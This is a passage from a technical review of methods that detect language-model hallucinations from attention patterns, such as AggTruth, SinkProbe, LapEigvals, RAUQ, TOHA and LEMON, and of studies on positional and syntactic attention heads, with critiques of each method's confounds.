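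**Data and labels.** Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9B answered 1,535 questions from Natural Questions and 896 from HotpotQA, and summarized 1,000 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum. GPT-4o labelled the tokens, and a logistic regression classified windows of eight tokens. The share of outputs that GPT-4o judged truthful ranged from 54.9% (Llama-2 on Natural Questions) to 92.6% (Gemma on CNN/DM).

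One human expert also labelled 75 samples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.7 between the expert and GPT-4o. If each had labelled half the samples as hallucinated, this would mean they agreed on 85% of them. Chuang and colleagues reported 97% agreement for summaries, but their evaluators saw GPT-4o's verdict and judged whether it was right, which makes agreement more likely.

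**Results.** Matys and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset, then tested them on another dataset for the same task and on two datasets for the other task. They summarize the results as a gap, which is how far a method's AUROC falls below the best score for that model and test set, as a percentage of the best score. The table below averages the best gaps they list for each measure over both training tasks:

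| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini | Gemma-2-9B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 5.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Sum | 2.0% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Entropy | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.2% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Cosine similarity | 4.5% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 6.3% |

No measure is best for every model. Entropy has the smallest gap for Llama-2 and cosine similarity has the smallest for Gemma, although cosine similarity is the worst on average. Matys and colleagues recommend the sum, partly because it is the fastest to compute.

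The more complicated measures do little better than the sum of attention to the passage. The sum contains no information about which passage tokens a head attends to or how the head compares with others, but its mean gap is almost the same as that of Jensen-Shannon distance. Cosine similarity, which ignores the sum, does worst on average. Much of the signal may therefore come from how much attention the passage gets rather than how that attention is distributed within it.

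These gaps are too optimistic as estimates of performance on new data because Matys and colleagues tried several methods for selecting heads and, for each measure, listed the method with the smallest gap on the test sets. The choice of heads can matter more than the choice of measure. For the sum on Llama-2 after training on questions, the gap was 6.8% with all heads and 2.0% with the best selection. A fair comparison would choose the heads on separate data and then test each measure once.

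**Comparison with hidden states.** Matys and colleagues also trained classifiers on hidden states from three layers of each model. These did well on the dataset they were trained on but often failed on others. For Llama-2, the layer-24 classifier scored 0.945 in validation on Natural Questions, 0.717 on HotpotQA and 0.625 on XSum. For Gemma, a classifier trained on final-layer hidden states from summarization scored 0.316 on HotpotQA, so it ranked supported text as more suspicious than hallucinated text.

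The attention-based detector didn't always transfer better than the one using hidden states. When both were trained on summaries from Llama-3.1, the detector using layer-24 hidden states scored 0.860 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.766 for the one using Jensen-Shannon distance. On Natural Questions, the Jensen-Shannon detector scored higher, at 0.853 compared with 0.768.

Volodichev and colleagues compared attention and hidden-state signals in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using answers written by other models. On HaluBench, detectors using seven attention statistics had F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for detectors using 64 hidden-state features. Adding attention features to detectors that already used other internal signals significantly improved F1 in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, and never significantly reduced it. Attention therefore contains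 some information that those other signals miss.

### Whether heads agree more or less on unsupported text

AggTruth's cosine measure is based on the idea that attention heads become similar when a model produces unreliable content, because the model has no clear focal point. The Jensen-Shannon results seem to confirm this, since for most datasets and models the mean distance between heads and their layer's average was greater when the text was supported.

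Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, found the opposite in vision-language models. They analysed descriptions of photographs, mainly by LLaVA-1.5-7B, and used a list of the objects in each photograph to separate real from hallucinated ones. For each word, they used KL divergence to measure how far each head's attention to the image was from the average over heads. When the divergence was greater, the word was more often hallucinated and the model was less certain which word to write. In an example from *SAKED* (2026), another vision-language study, heads agreed more on where to attend for "bus", which was in the image, than for "people", which wasn't.

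The two main studies use closely related measures. Li and colleagues average each head's KL divergence from the mean distribution, which gives exactly the JSD among the heads. AggTruth takes the square root of the JSD between each head and the mean. Li and colleagues first rescale each head's attention to the image so that it sums to 1, while AggTruth keeps the passage weights as they are and puts the remaining attention in the extra entry.

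This difference could reverse the result. Suppose a layer has two heads, and a passage has two tokens, A and B. For a supported word, each head puts 0.4 of its attention on the passage. One head splits this between A and B in the ratio 3:1, and the other in the ratio 1:3. For an unsupported word, each head puts only 0.04 of its attention on the passage, one entirely on A and the other entirely on B.

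| | Attention to the passage | JSD with an entry for the rest | JSD after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported word | 0.4 | 0.052 | 0.131 |
| Unsupported word | 0.04 | 0.028 | 0.693 |

Heads agree more on the unsupported word under AggTruth's approach, but less after rescaling. A drop in attention to the supplied material could explain this difference, and both studies report one. Matys and colleagues found that most heads gave the passage less attention during hallucinated text. Li and colleagues found that hallucinated words tended to appear late in a description, when attention to the image had declined. Such a drop makes heads look more alike under AggTruth's approach, whereas rescaling removes that effect and gives full weight to any small differences that remain.

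Attention sinks fit this explanation. If heads attend to the start marker when the text contains nothing relevant to them, as Barbero and colleagues saw in one Gemma head, more of their attention goes into AggTruth's extra entry, where it counts as agreement between heads. The heads would then be similar because they all put little attention on the passage, rather than because they spread their attention over it in the same way.

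The type of input may matter as well. A photograph has no region for an absent object, so heads have no obvious place to converge. A passage can contain a plausible wrong answer, such as the year the tunnel opened, and many heads may attend to it together. The labels also differ, because Li and colleagues classify individual words for objects, while AggTruth classifies windows that include punctuation and grammatical words.

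Layer choice is a less convincing explanation. Li and colleagues average over all layers, so layers with opposite patterns could cancel out. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) found that the direction of several attention signals in vision-language models varies across heads. In AggTruth, however, nearly all heads showed the same direction on some datasets, so a few unusual layers can't explain the result there.

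Li and colleagues argue mathematically that disagreement between heads weakens generalization, but one of their two theorems bounds a model's complexity using the sizes of each head's weight matrices. The bound is lowest when those sizes are balanced. This doesn't measure disagreement in attention, because two heads can have matrices of equal size and attend to completely different tokens.

Their method for reducing hallucinations lowered the rate of hallucinated objects on a standard sentence-level measure from 55.4% to 16.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. But the method both strengthens attention to the image and makes heads more consistent, so this result doesn't show which change was responsible either. Computing both versions of the JSD on the same text, with words matched for total attention to the passage, would separate agreement between heads from the amount of attention.

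### Finding a source and checking support

Attention is better at locating a statement's source. In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) used it to find the source passage for each phrase in an answer. For every answer token, their method selects the two document tokens that receive the most attention in one middle layer, then discards isolated tokens because these are often attention sinks.

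Attention for a single word can be ambiguous. When a model writes "one" in "one million dollars in 2012", it hasn't yet written the full amount or the year. The method therefore uses grammatical analysis to add the attention of other words in the same statement. This version was more accurate than GPT-4, which identified the right passage for 90.6% of phrases on one dataset and the right sentence for 62.1% on another.

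Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, tested whether the same attention can both locate sources and detect unsupported statements. Qwen3-8B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with extra medical training, summarized doctor-patient conversations and wrote conclusions for chest X-ray reports. For each generated token, the method averages attention over all layers and heads, then sums it within each source sentence. The sentence with the largest total is the token's source, and that total is the token's groundedness score. The method cites a source for a generated sentence when enough of the sentence's tokens share that source, and it combines the tokens' scores into a score for the sentence.

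The method located sources well. On text-only inputs, with sources chosen by Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference, its F1 for Qwen3 was 92 on radiology reports and 88 on conversations. For HuatuoGPT, the scores were 97 and 94. The other methods were weak competitors, scoring only 29 to 42, compared with 27 to 31 for random choice.

Detecting unfaithful sentences was much harder. Claude labelled 38% of each model's sentences as unsupported or only partly supported. The groundedness score detected these with an AUROC of 0.586 for Qwen3 and 0.767 for HuatuoGPT. The comparison method, embedding confidence, does not use attention. It measures how similar a generated sentence is to the closest source sentence, and its AUROC was 0.697 for Qwen3 and 0.764 for HuatuoGPT.

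Yan and colleagues tried six ways of combining the token scores and report the best for each model, so even 0.586 is a best-case figure. The average, which worked best for HuatuoGPT, gave 0.518 for Qwen3. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%, but withholding Qwen3's low-scoring sentences gave at most a small improvement.

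Yan and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to medical training, which they think makes attention more structured. However, HuatuoGPT builds on Qwen2.5-VL, not Qwen3, so the two models also differ in other ways. Comparing HuatuoGPT with the version of Qwen2.5-VL it started from would isolate the effect of medical training.

Position in the summary may also affect the scores. In the study's four examples, groundedness mostly declines from the start of a summary to the end, and the fabricated medical claims come last, so a score that simply fell with position would also flag them. In both radiology examples, the heading "IMPRESSION:" scored about as high as the best-supported sentence, although it makes no claim.

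Correctly locating a source also left many errors undetected. Among Qwen3 sentences with correctly identified sources, 58% were faithful, compared with 42% of the others. The figures for HuatuoGPT were 63% and 42%. The Qwen3 percentages can't both be exact, because the reported overall rate of 62.2% is higher than either. If the figures for both models are roughly right, more than a third of the sentences with correct sources contained something those sources didn't support.

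In one radiology report, fluid around the right lung had decreased and fluid around the left lung was unchanged. Qwen3 summarized this as "stable or decreased", losing the difference between the two sides. Finding the report's sentences about fluid correctly identifies the summary's source, but someone has to compare the meaning of those sentences with the summary to find the mistake.

The same is true of direct contradictions. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, that sentence is the relevant source for both "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1935". Ding and colleagues therefore distinguish finding evidence from detecting unfaithful text and from fact verification, where the evidence may support or contradict a claim. Low attention to the passage is a more plausible warning sign for an invented addition, such as a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, because the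 passage contains nothing relevant to it.

Published scores don't show how much better attention detects additions than contradictions. Chuang and colleagues told GPT-4o to reject an answer for either incorrect or unsupported information, and Yan and colleagues combined fabricated claims with minor inaccuracies when they computed AUROC. A detector that found most additions and missed most contradictions could still score well on such labels if additions were more common.

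## What trained attention detectors respond to

A trained probe can reach a high AUROC by using anything in the attention maps that correlates with errors. That could be missing evidence, but it could also be the length of the answer, the kinds of words in it, or the model's uncertainty.

### Sink scores

Binkowski and colleagues call their detector SinkProbe. For every head, it gives each token of the prompt and answer a sink score, which is the average attention the token receives from itself and all later tokens. In an attention map, this is the average of the token's column, ignoring the masked entries. The following map is invented:

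| Attention from | to start marker | to "It" | to "opened" | to "1932" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 1 | | | |
| "It" | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| "opened" | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | |
| "1932" | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Sink score** | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Sink score minus self-attention** | −0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

SinkProbe sorts each head's scores and keeps the k largest, without recording which tokens they belong to. With k = 2, a head whose two largest scores are 0.80 and 0.20 contributes those two numbers. A logistic regression then uses the numbers from all heads to predict whether the answer is wrong.

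Across four models and seven datasets, SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.778 on TruthfulQA to 0.890 on HaluEval-QA. Most of its leads over the next-best method were about 1% or less, and many were smaller than the variation between test folds. All six competing methods also used attention, so the results show that sink scores summarize attention maps well, but they don't show that attention is better than simpler signals.

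The number of features is fixed, but their values depend on text length, although Binkowski and colleagues describe the features as independent of it. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token's sink score is 0.18 in a 20-token text and 0.05 in a 100-token text.

A token's score also depends on its position. In a head that always attends to the previous token, the last token has a score of 0, and the tokens before it have scores of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, regardless of the words. Tokens near the end get high scores easily because their scores average over few later tokens. This may partly explain why the largest sink is nearly always in the prompt, while lower-ranked sinks are often in the answer, especially on the mathematics dataset GSM8K.

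The highest-ranked sinks are mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers, so the probe relies heavily on attention to tokens that state no facts. It also needs few of its features; with an L1 penalty, the regression kept between 38 of 6,720 and 510 of 12,800, depending on the model and dataset. Features from the middle and final layers contributed most.

### LapEigvals and the start marker

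Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, started from a different hypothesis, that hallucinations come from bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. Their detector, LapEigvals, treats each attention map as a graph in which tokens are nodes and attention weights are links. It then computes the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix often used to study how well a network is connected.

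The causal mask makes the Laplacian's eigenvalues easy to compute. It leaves zeros on one side of the diagonal, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. LapEigvals keeps the k largest from each head, compresses them to 512 numbers and uses logistic regression to predict whether the answer is wrong.

Binkowski and colleagues later pointed out that each eigenvalue equals the token's sink score minus its attention to itself, as in the last row of the table. This is the only exact equation they give relating sink scores to an earlier detector. They say the lookback ratio has no algebraic relation to sink scores and is connected to them only because attention weights sum to 1.

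Once self-attention is subtracted, the start marker can never rank above the last token. The start marker is the first token, so it can attend only to itself. Its self-attention is therefore 1 and its eigenvalue can't be above 0, while the last token's eigenvalue is always 0. In the example, the start marker drops from first place to last. LapEigvals will usually leave out the strongest sink unless k is close to the number of tokens.

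LapEigvals still performs almost as well as SinkProbe. In the SinkProbe experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, LapEigvals scored 0.878 on HaluEval-QA and 0.787 on NQ-Open, while SinkProbe scored 0.890 and 0.789. The start marker's own score is evidently not essential, although the other scores indirectly reflect it because more attention to the start marker leaves less for everything else.

The results don't confirm the bottleneck hypothesis either. The eigenvalues depend on how much attention each token receives in total, but not on which later tokens that attention comes from. Two attention maps can therefore route information very differently and still have the same eigenvalues.

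In the original tests on Llama-3.1-8B, LapEigvals did better than the other attention-based methods on five of six datasets, with AUROCs from 0.791 to 0.889 on those five. AttentionScore, a competing method that averages the logarithm of each token's self-attention and needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.532 on TriviaQA. When Binkowski and colleagues trained a classifier on the same quantity for each head separately, the AUROC rose to 0.842. Most of that performance comes from learning which heads matter and in which direction.

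The eigenvalues also differed significantly between right and wrong TriviaQA answers in 91% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads. A difference this widespread could come from a property of the whole text, such as its length, that affects nearly every head.

### Do sinks show that a model has stopped using its input?

Binkowski and colleagues interpret sinks as a sign that the model has moved from attention grounded in the input to compressed computation dominated by what it learned in training. As part of their evidence, they argue that a sink affects the model's computation only if its value vector is large, and that SinkProbe relies mainly on such sinks.

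This rests on an indirect measurement. For Llama-3.2-3B on two datasets, the paper compared how much the probe relies on each layer with how much longer the output vectors of that layer's heads are for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. Both peaked in the middle layers but diverged in some others.

But an output vector can be longer without any long value vectors. If a head splits its attention equally between two perpendicular value vectors of length 1, its output has length 0.71. With 90% of the attention on one of them, the length is 0.91. The longer outputs may therefore come from concentrated attention, which sink scores already measure. The finding also doesn't explain the largest sink, usually the start marker, because its value vector tends to be very short. That sink's score is more likely to be informative because it shows how much attention the head has left for other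 tokens.

A bigger problem for the claim about priors is that TriviaQA and NQ-Open supply no passage, so the model has to answer from memory whether it is right or wrong. A detector that separates right from wrong answers on these datasets can't be detecting a move from supplied evidence to memory.

The models may not have seen passages for SQuADv2 or HaluEval-QA either. The dataset table labels SQuADv2 "no context", and 76% to 82% of the answers counted as hallucinations, which would be a very high error rate for models that could read the relevant passage. On HaluEval-QA, the rate was 65% to 74%.

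The direction of the effect is also unclear. The claim implies that hallucinated answers have stronger sinks. But the published importance scores add up the absolute values of the probe's coefficients, so a feature counts as important whether a stronger sink makes the probe predict an error or a correct answer. Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that sink scores are correlational, so they don't show that sinks cause hallucinations.

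A more direct test would be to ask the model the same questions with and without a passage and record whether each answer came from the passage or from memory. If sinks indicate reliance on memory, they should be stronger for answers from memory even when those answers are correct.

### Heads that look one token back

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, found a signal much closer to the token being judged. They asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head in layer 29 gave fairly high attention to the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where this attention dropped sharply.

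They then compared correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions, classifying each answer by its similarity to a reference answer. The head in each layer with the most attention to the preceding token showed a clear difference between the two groups, but the difference nearly disappeared when they averaged over all heads. Of the six preceding tokens, the difference in attention was largest for the immediately preceding one, smaller for the one before it, and almost zero for the rest.

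This is hard to reconcile with the idea that detectors measure whether a model attends to evidence. A supplied passage is usually far more than two tokens away, and the preceding token is normally one the model has just written. The King Henry question came with no passage. If these heads attend less to the preceding token at an error, they must attend more to other tokens, which could even be in the prompt.

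Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a hallucinating model relies more on general expectations about what comes next, which draws attention away from the immediate context. The type of word could also matter. The measurement uses the attention at "falcon" itself, after the model has chosen the word, so a correct but equally unexpected noun might cause the same drop. Testing this would require comparing correct and incorrect words of the same type and similar probability.

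Their detector, RAUQ, needs no labelled examples. In each layer, it selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token and gives every token of the answer a confidence score:

cᵢ = α · pᵢ + (1 − α) · aᵢ · cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token, aᵢ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and cᵢ₋₁ is the preceding token's confidence. The first token's confidence is its probability. RAUQ averages −log cᵢ over the answer for each layer in the middle third of the model and uses the highest average as its uncertainty score.

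For base models, α is 0.2. If a token has probability 0.9 and the preceding token's confidence is 0.8, reducing aᵢ from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the token's confidence from 0.69 to 0.31. For instruction-tuned models, α is 0.9, so the attention term has a weight of only 0.1, and a measure based on the entropy of the next-token probabilities replaces pᵢ.

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how much average answer quality improves when the most uncertain answers are withheld. On this measure, where higher is better, RAUQ averaged 0.413 over 12 datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. A version of AttentionScore that used the answer's tokens and the selected heads, but no probabilities, averaged 0.144. Attention alone was much weaker than attention combined with probabilities, but removing it from RAUQ's formula often made the results substantially worse. Replacing attention with another measure of each token's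 influence reduced performance by only 0.4% on average, so the method doesn't depend on attention weights specifically.

Most of the wrong answers that RAUQ rated as certain were common misconceptions. This is consistent with RAUQ detecting uncertainty, since a model can be confident about a falsehood that appeared often in its training data.

### Linking the answer to the prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a detector designed specifically for answers based on supplied text. TOHA also treats an attention map as a graph, but it turns each weight w into a distance of 1 − w, so tokens linked by strong attention are close together. It then merges the whole prompt into one point and finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to that point, directly or through other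 answer tokens. The head's score is the total length of these links divided by the number of answer tokens. A high score is supposed to mean that the answer is poorly connected to the prompt.

Suppose the answer is "in 1932". If "in" puts 0.6 of its attention on a passage token and "1932" puts 0.9 on the same year in the passage, the links have lengths 0.4 and 0.1 and the score is 0.25. The score would be the same if "1932" put that 0.9 on the wrong year or the start marker, because both are part of the prompt.

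A head's score is at most the average, over the answer tokens, of one minus the token's largest attention weight on an earlier token, because linking each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most is always a valid solution. TOHA therefore largely measures how concentrated attention is, much as entropy does.

Bazarova and colleagues found that tokens in hallucinated answers commonly link either to the start marker or, because their attention is spread thinly, to seemingly random places in the prompt. Only thin attention explains a high score. Strong attention to the start marker creates a short link, which lowers the score even though it carries no information about the passage.

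TOHA averages the scores of up to six heads. Although Bazarova and colleagues describe it as training-free, they chose the heads using labelled examples from the question-answering part of the RAGTruth dataset. In both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two of the four heads that best separated hallucinated from supported answers were the same on all three datasets they compared. Each model has about a thousand heads, so this overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

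The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.560 for Mistral-7B on descriptions of structured data to 0.883 for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD. It did better than the entropy of the model's token probabilities in 14 of 16 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. On RAGTruth questions with Mistral-7B, the detector scored only slightly higher than entropy (0.720 versus 0.701), while a linear probe on hidden states reached 0.841 when trained on the same task.

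Bazarova and colleagues also report that TOHA usually beats hidden-state probes trained on a different task. However, a third of these comparisons used question answering as the test task, and TOHA's heads were chosen using question-answering data, so only the probes had to transfer to a new task in those cases.

### Transfer to unseen models

If a probe gives each numbered head its own coefficient, it should fail on a new model in which other heads do the same job. *LEMON* illustrates this with a restaurant description in which Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both stated that the restaurant is open from Monday to Sunday, although the supplied data listed it as closed on Mondays. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so heads can be matched by number, but the correlation between their lookback ratios at the word "Sunday" was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30 had a ratio near the maximum in one model and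 close to zero in the other.

The detector LEMON is a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph. The nodes are tokens, described by their self-attention and the probability the model gave them, and the links are attention weights. LEMON gives the same result regardless of the order of the heads in a layer, because reordering them, along with the matrix that combines their outputs, does not change the model's behaviour.

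The researchers trained each detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. The task was to find hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth summaries, answers and descriptions of data. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.514 |
| Lookback Lens with heads matched by a separate procedure | 0.571 |
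| Token probability, no training | 0.598 |
| Trained network using probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON without probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Lookback Lens and the hidden-state probe did little better than guessing on new models. Their coefficients no longer applied to the right features, so they may still have learned something useful about the original models. LEMON did better, which suggests that different models share some of the attention signal when a detector doesn't depend on how heads are numbered.

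The probability-only network is the fairest comparison for LEMON. LEMON gains about 0.10 over untrained token probabilities. Training on probabilities alone gives half of that gain, and adding attention gives the other half, about 0.05. Without probabilities, LEMON is only slightly better than the probability-only network.

The researchers then tested the same detectors on ten other models that answered questions without a passage. LEMON's average AUROC was 0.677, almost the same as before, compared with 0.538 for token probability, though each test used only about 50 to 100 answers. The detectors were trained on tasks in which hallucinations conflicted with supplied text or went beyond it, so whatever carries over to questions without a passage can't be specific to missing support in a passage.

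A signal that transfers between models could still come from surface structure. Most models write longer answers to some prompts than to others, and invented details may often be names or numbers in every model. Because LEMON preserves token order, it could also learn where in an answer mistakes usually occur.

### Which simpler explanations were tested

The detectors' evaluations differ in the simpler signals they included for comparison:

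| Detector | Length | Position | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SinkProbe | none | none | none |
| LapEigvals | none | none | none |
| RAUQ | no length-only baseline; sequence probability, which falls as answers get longer, was included | attention at distances of one to six tokens, but no position-only baseline | sequence probability, perplexity and a version of RAUQ without attention |
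| TOHA | none, although the score is divided by answer length | none | token entropy |
| LEMON | none | none | token probability and a trained network using probabilities only |

None of these comparisons includes a classifier trained on length or position alone. This matters because answer length alone predicted errors to some extent in van Dijk's study. Dividing a score by length, as TOHA does, isn't a substitute for such a classifier, since attention also tends to spread more thinly over longer texts.

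The evidence for RAUQ and LEMON is stronger in one respect than the evidence for SinkProbe and LapEigvals, because it shows that attention improves predictions even when the detector already has the model's output probabilities. Attention maps therefore contain some information about errors that a single probability for each token doesn't capture.

That information could be related to grounding without depending directly on the passage. When the passage doesn't support a statement, the model may become uncertain, and this uncertainty may change its attention. A detector that responds to the change would find many unsupported statements, but it would miss those the model makes confidently and flag supported statements to which the model assigns low probability. If the unsupported answers in a benchmark are also the uncertain ones, high accuracy doesn't show whether a detector responds to the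 evidence or to the model's uncertainty.

To test whether attention detectors respond to grounding, researchers would need answers labeled for support rather than correctness, and a baseline probe that already uses answer length, token position, word type and output probability. They would also need test cases with confident answers that lack support and uncertain answers that have it. If adding attention to the probe still improved its predictions in those cases, that would be much better evidence that attention reflects grounding.

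## Position, syntax and repetition in attention patterns

Many attention heads follow patterns that don't depend on facts. Some attend to the previous token, some to a grammatically related word, and some to an earlier copy of the current word. Attention agreement can therefore be high even when a text is false or doesn't support an answer.

### Positional and syntactic heads

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, examined the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The first token received 57% of the attention on average, so they excluded it when measuring how much each head's attention varied between sentences. A head that attends purely by position gives the same weights whatever the sentence says, so its variability is close to 0.

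Many heads in the first layers were positional. Attention matched grammar best in the middle layers, where it most often connected grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. The deepest layers attended over the longest distances, and some of their heads had narrow roles, such as connecting an acronym to the phrase it stands for.

A head's match with grammar was the share of its attention that fell on grammatically related pairs of tokens. The head with the best match, 0.42, also had the lowest variability of any head, 0.004. Its match came entirely from position, because it attends to the previous token and 42% of neighbouring token pairs in these sentences were grammatically related.

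Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, guarded against this mistake in their study of BERT, an early Google transformer that reads text in both directions. They compared the best head for each grammatical relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance:

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
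| Noun and determiner ("the bridge") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Two nouns ("railway bridge") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads clearly follow grammar rather than distance, but a true sentence and a false one can have the same grammar, as in "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923". Another head linked a mention to an earlier mention of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy. Choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time, so word matching alone could account for much of the head's accuracy.

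Clark and colleagues also computed the JSD between every pair of BERT's heads and found that heads in the same layer tended to be similar. They suggest that this redundancy may come from attention dropout, a training method that randomly sets some attention weights to zero. Shared attention to separator tokens, which mark the end of each passage, may also contribute. In layers 6 to 10, these tokens received over half the attention, and the formula for comparing heads doesn't exclude them. As with attention sinks, this shared weight lowers the JSD between heads even if they distribute the rest of their attention differently.

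### Recurring map shapes

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted BERT's attention maps into five shapes:

- **Vertical** maps have stripes where every position attends to the same special tokens.
- **Diagonal** maps show attention to the previous or next token.
- **Vertical and diagonal** maps combine these two patterns.
- **Block** maps show each sentence attending to itself.
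- **Heterogeneous** maps vary with the input and have no fixed structure.

They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier to label more. Heterogeneous maps, which they considered most likely to reflect linguistic content, made up 32% to 61% of the total, depending on the task. The rest followed adjacent tokens, special tokens or sentence boundaries.

Kovaleva and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on seven language tasks and computed the cosine similarity between each head's flattened attention maps before and after. The last two layers changed most on every task except judging whether two questions have the same meaning. They conclude that these layers encode task-specific features. However, unchanged stripes could keep cosine similarity high in earlier layers even if fine-tuning rearranged the smaller attention weights.

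*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) found the same five shapes in attention weights, but the vertical and diagonal shapes faded when it measured how much each input token contributed to the result. A stripe on an attention map is therefore a poor guide to which words influenced the hidden states. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) reports slightly lower JSD between heads on Java code than on English, possibly because code repeats tokens and syntax.

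### Positional heads in newer models

Models larger than BERT and GPT-2 also have positional heads. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B. They looked for heads that put at least 10% of their attention, on average, on the token a fixed number of positions back. All three models had such heads for distances of less than five tokens.

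The researchers first used 500 ordinary prompts of 6,000 tokens, then 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens. Attention at the fixed distance was generally at least as high on the random text, and for most heads it stayed above half its original value. These heads therefore produce their pattern even without meaningful text.

The explanation lies in how these models encode position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. In most heads it also depends on the tokens themselves. In the positional heads, however, the queries and keys before rotation point in nearly the same direction for every token, so the score from position i to position j is approximately

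score(i, j) = Σ Aₗ cos(θₗ(i − j) + φₗ)

The model's design fixes the angles θₗ, and Aₗ and φₗ barely change from token to token. Attention therefore varies mainly with the distance i − j, and is highest at the distance where the cosine waves reinforce each other.

A head that attends only in this way would have nearly the same attention map for a correct passage, a false passage and random text of equal length. But the 10% threshold is low enough that a head can pass it and still distribute most of its attention according to content, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads are purely positional.

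### Agreement between models

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared attention across Meta's LLaMA models and two instruction-tuned descendants, Alpaca and Vicuna, in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*. They gave the models sentences from five English science articles. They averaged attention over the heads in each layer, or in each quarter of the layers if the models had different depths, then dropped the start marker and rescaled the remaining attention.

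They call their measure JSD, but the published formula averages the KL divergences in the two directions instead of comparing each distribution with their midpoint, so its values can exceed 0.693, the maximum for JSD. The formula also sums over the words of a sentence, so longer sentences tend to give higher values.

Because the raw values are hard to interpret, Gao and colleagues used the divergence between two versions of Vicuna-13B as a reference. The versions had the same training data and differed only slightly in their separators and loss calculation. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention by more than this reference in all three model families. Instruction tuning did so only for Vicuna-13B.

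Gao and colleagues attribute the first result to scale, but the reference biases the comparison toward that conclusion. Both versions of Vicuna-13B started from the same LLaMA model, whereas the 7B and 13B LLaMA models were trained separately. Two separately trained models of the same size might also differ by more than the reference.

Instruction tuning had a clearer effect when the prompt contained an instruction. Adding "Please translate this sentence into German:" changed attention within the sentence in all the models. In the deeper layers, the effect faded in LLaMA but grew in the tuned models, Alpaca and Vicuna. In most layers, five random words in place of the instruction didn't produce this difference between tuned and untuned models. A change in task can therefore change attention within a sentence, even though the sentence asserts the same thing.

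Part of the models' attention followed three simple patterns: attending to the first, previous or current word. The 13B models relied on these patterns less than the 7B models, especially in deeper layers. Two models that share such patterns will have somewhat similar attention on any sentence.

A much broader comparison suggests that models also agree for reasons other than position. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared 67 open models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters on 850 documents. For each model, they computed how much attention every token received, summed over all heads and averaged over positions. They weighted attention by the length of the vector the head writes from that token, which reduces the influence of sinks with short value vectors. They assigned each token's value to its characters so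 that they could compare models with different tokenizers. They also subtracted the average for each of 50 position ranges.

The average Spearman correlation between one model and the consensus of the others was 0.87 on the same document and 0.02 on different documents. Deleting punctuation and spaces raised the agreement slightly. Models therefore agree on which words in a particular text receive attention, and position and punctuation don't explain this agreement. They agree much less on how attention is divided among heads at different depths, where the correlation between models with different architectures was 0.37.

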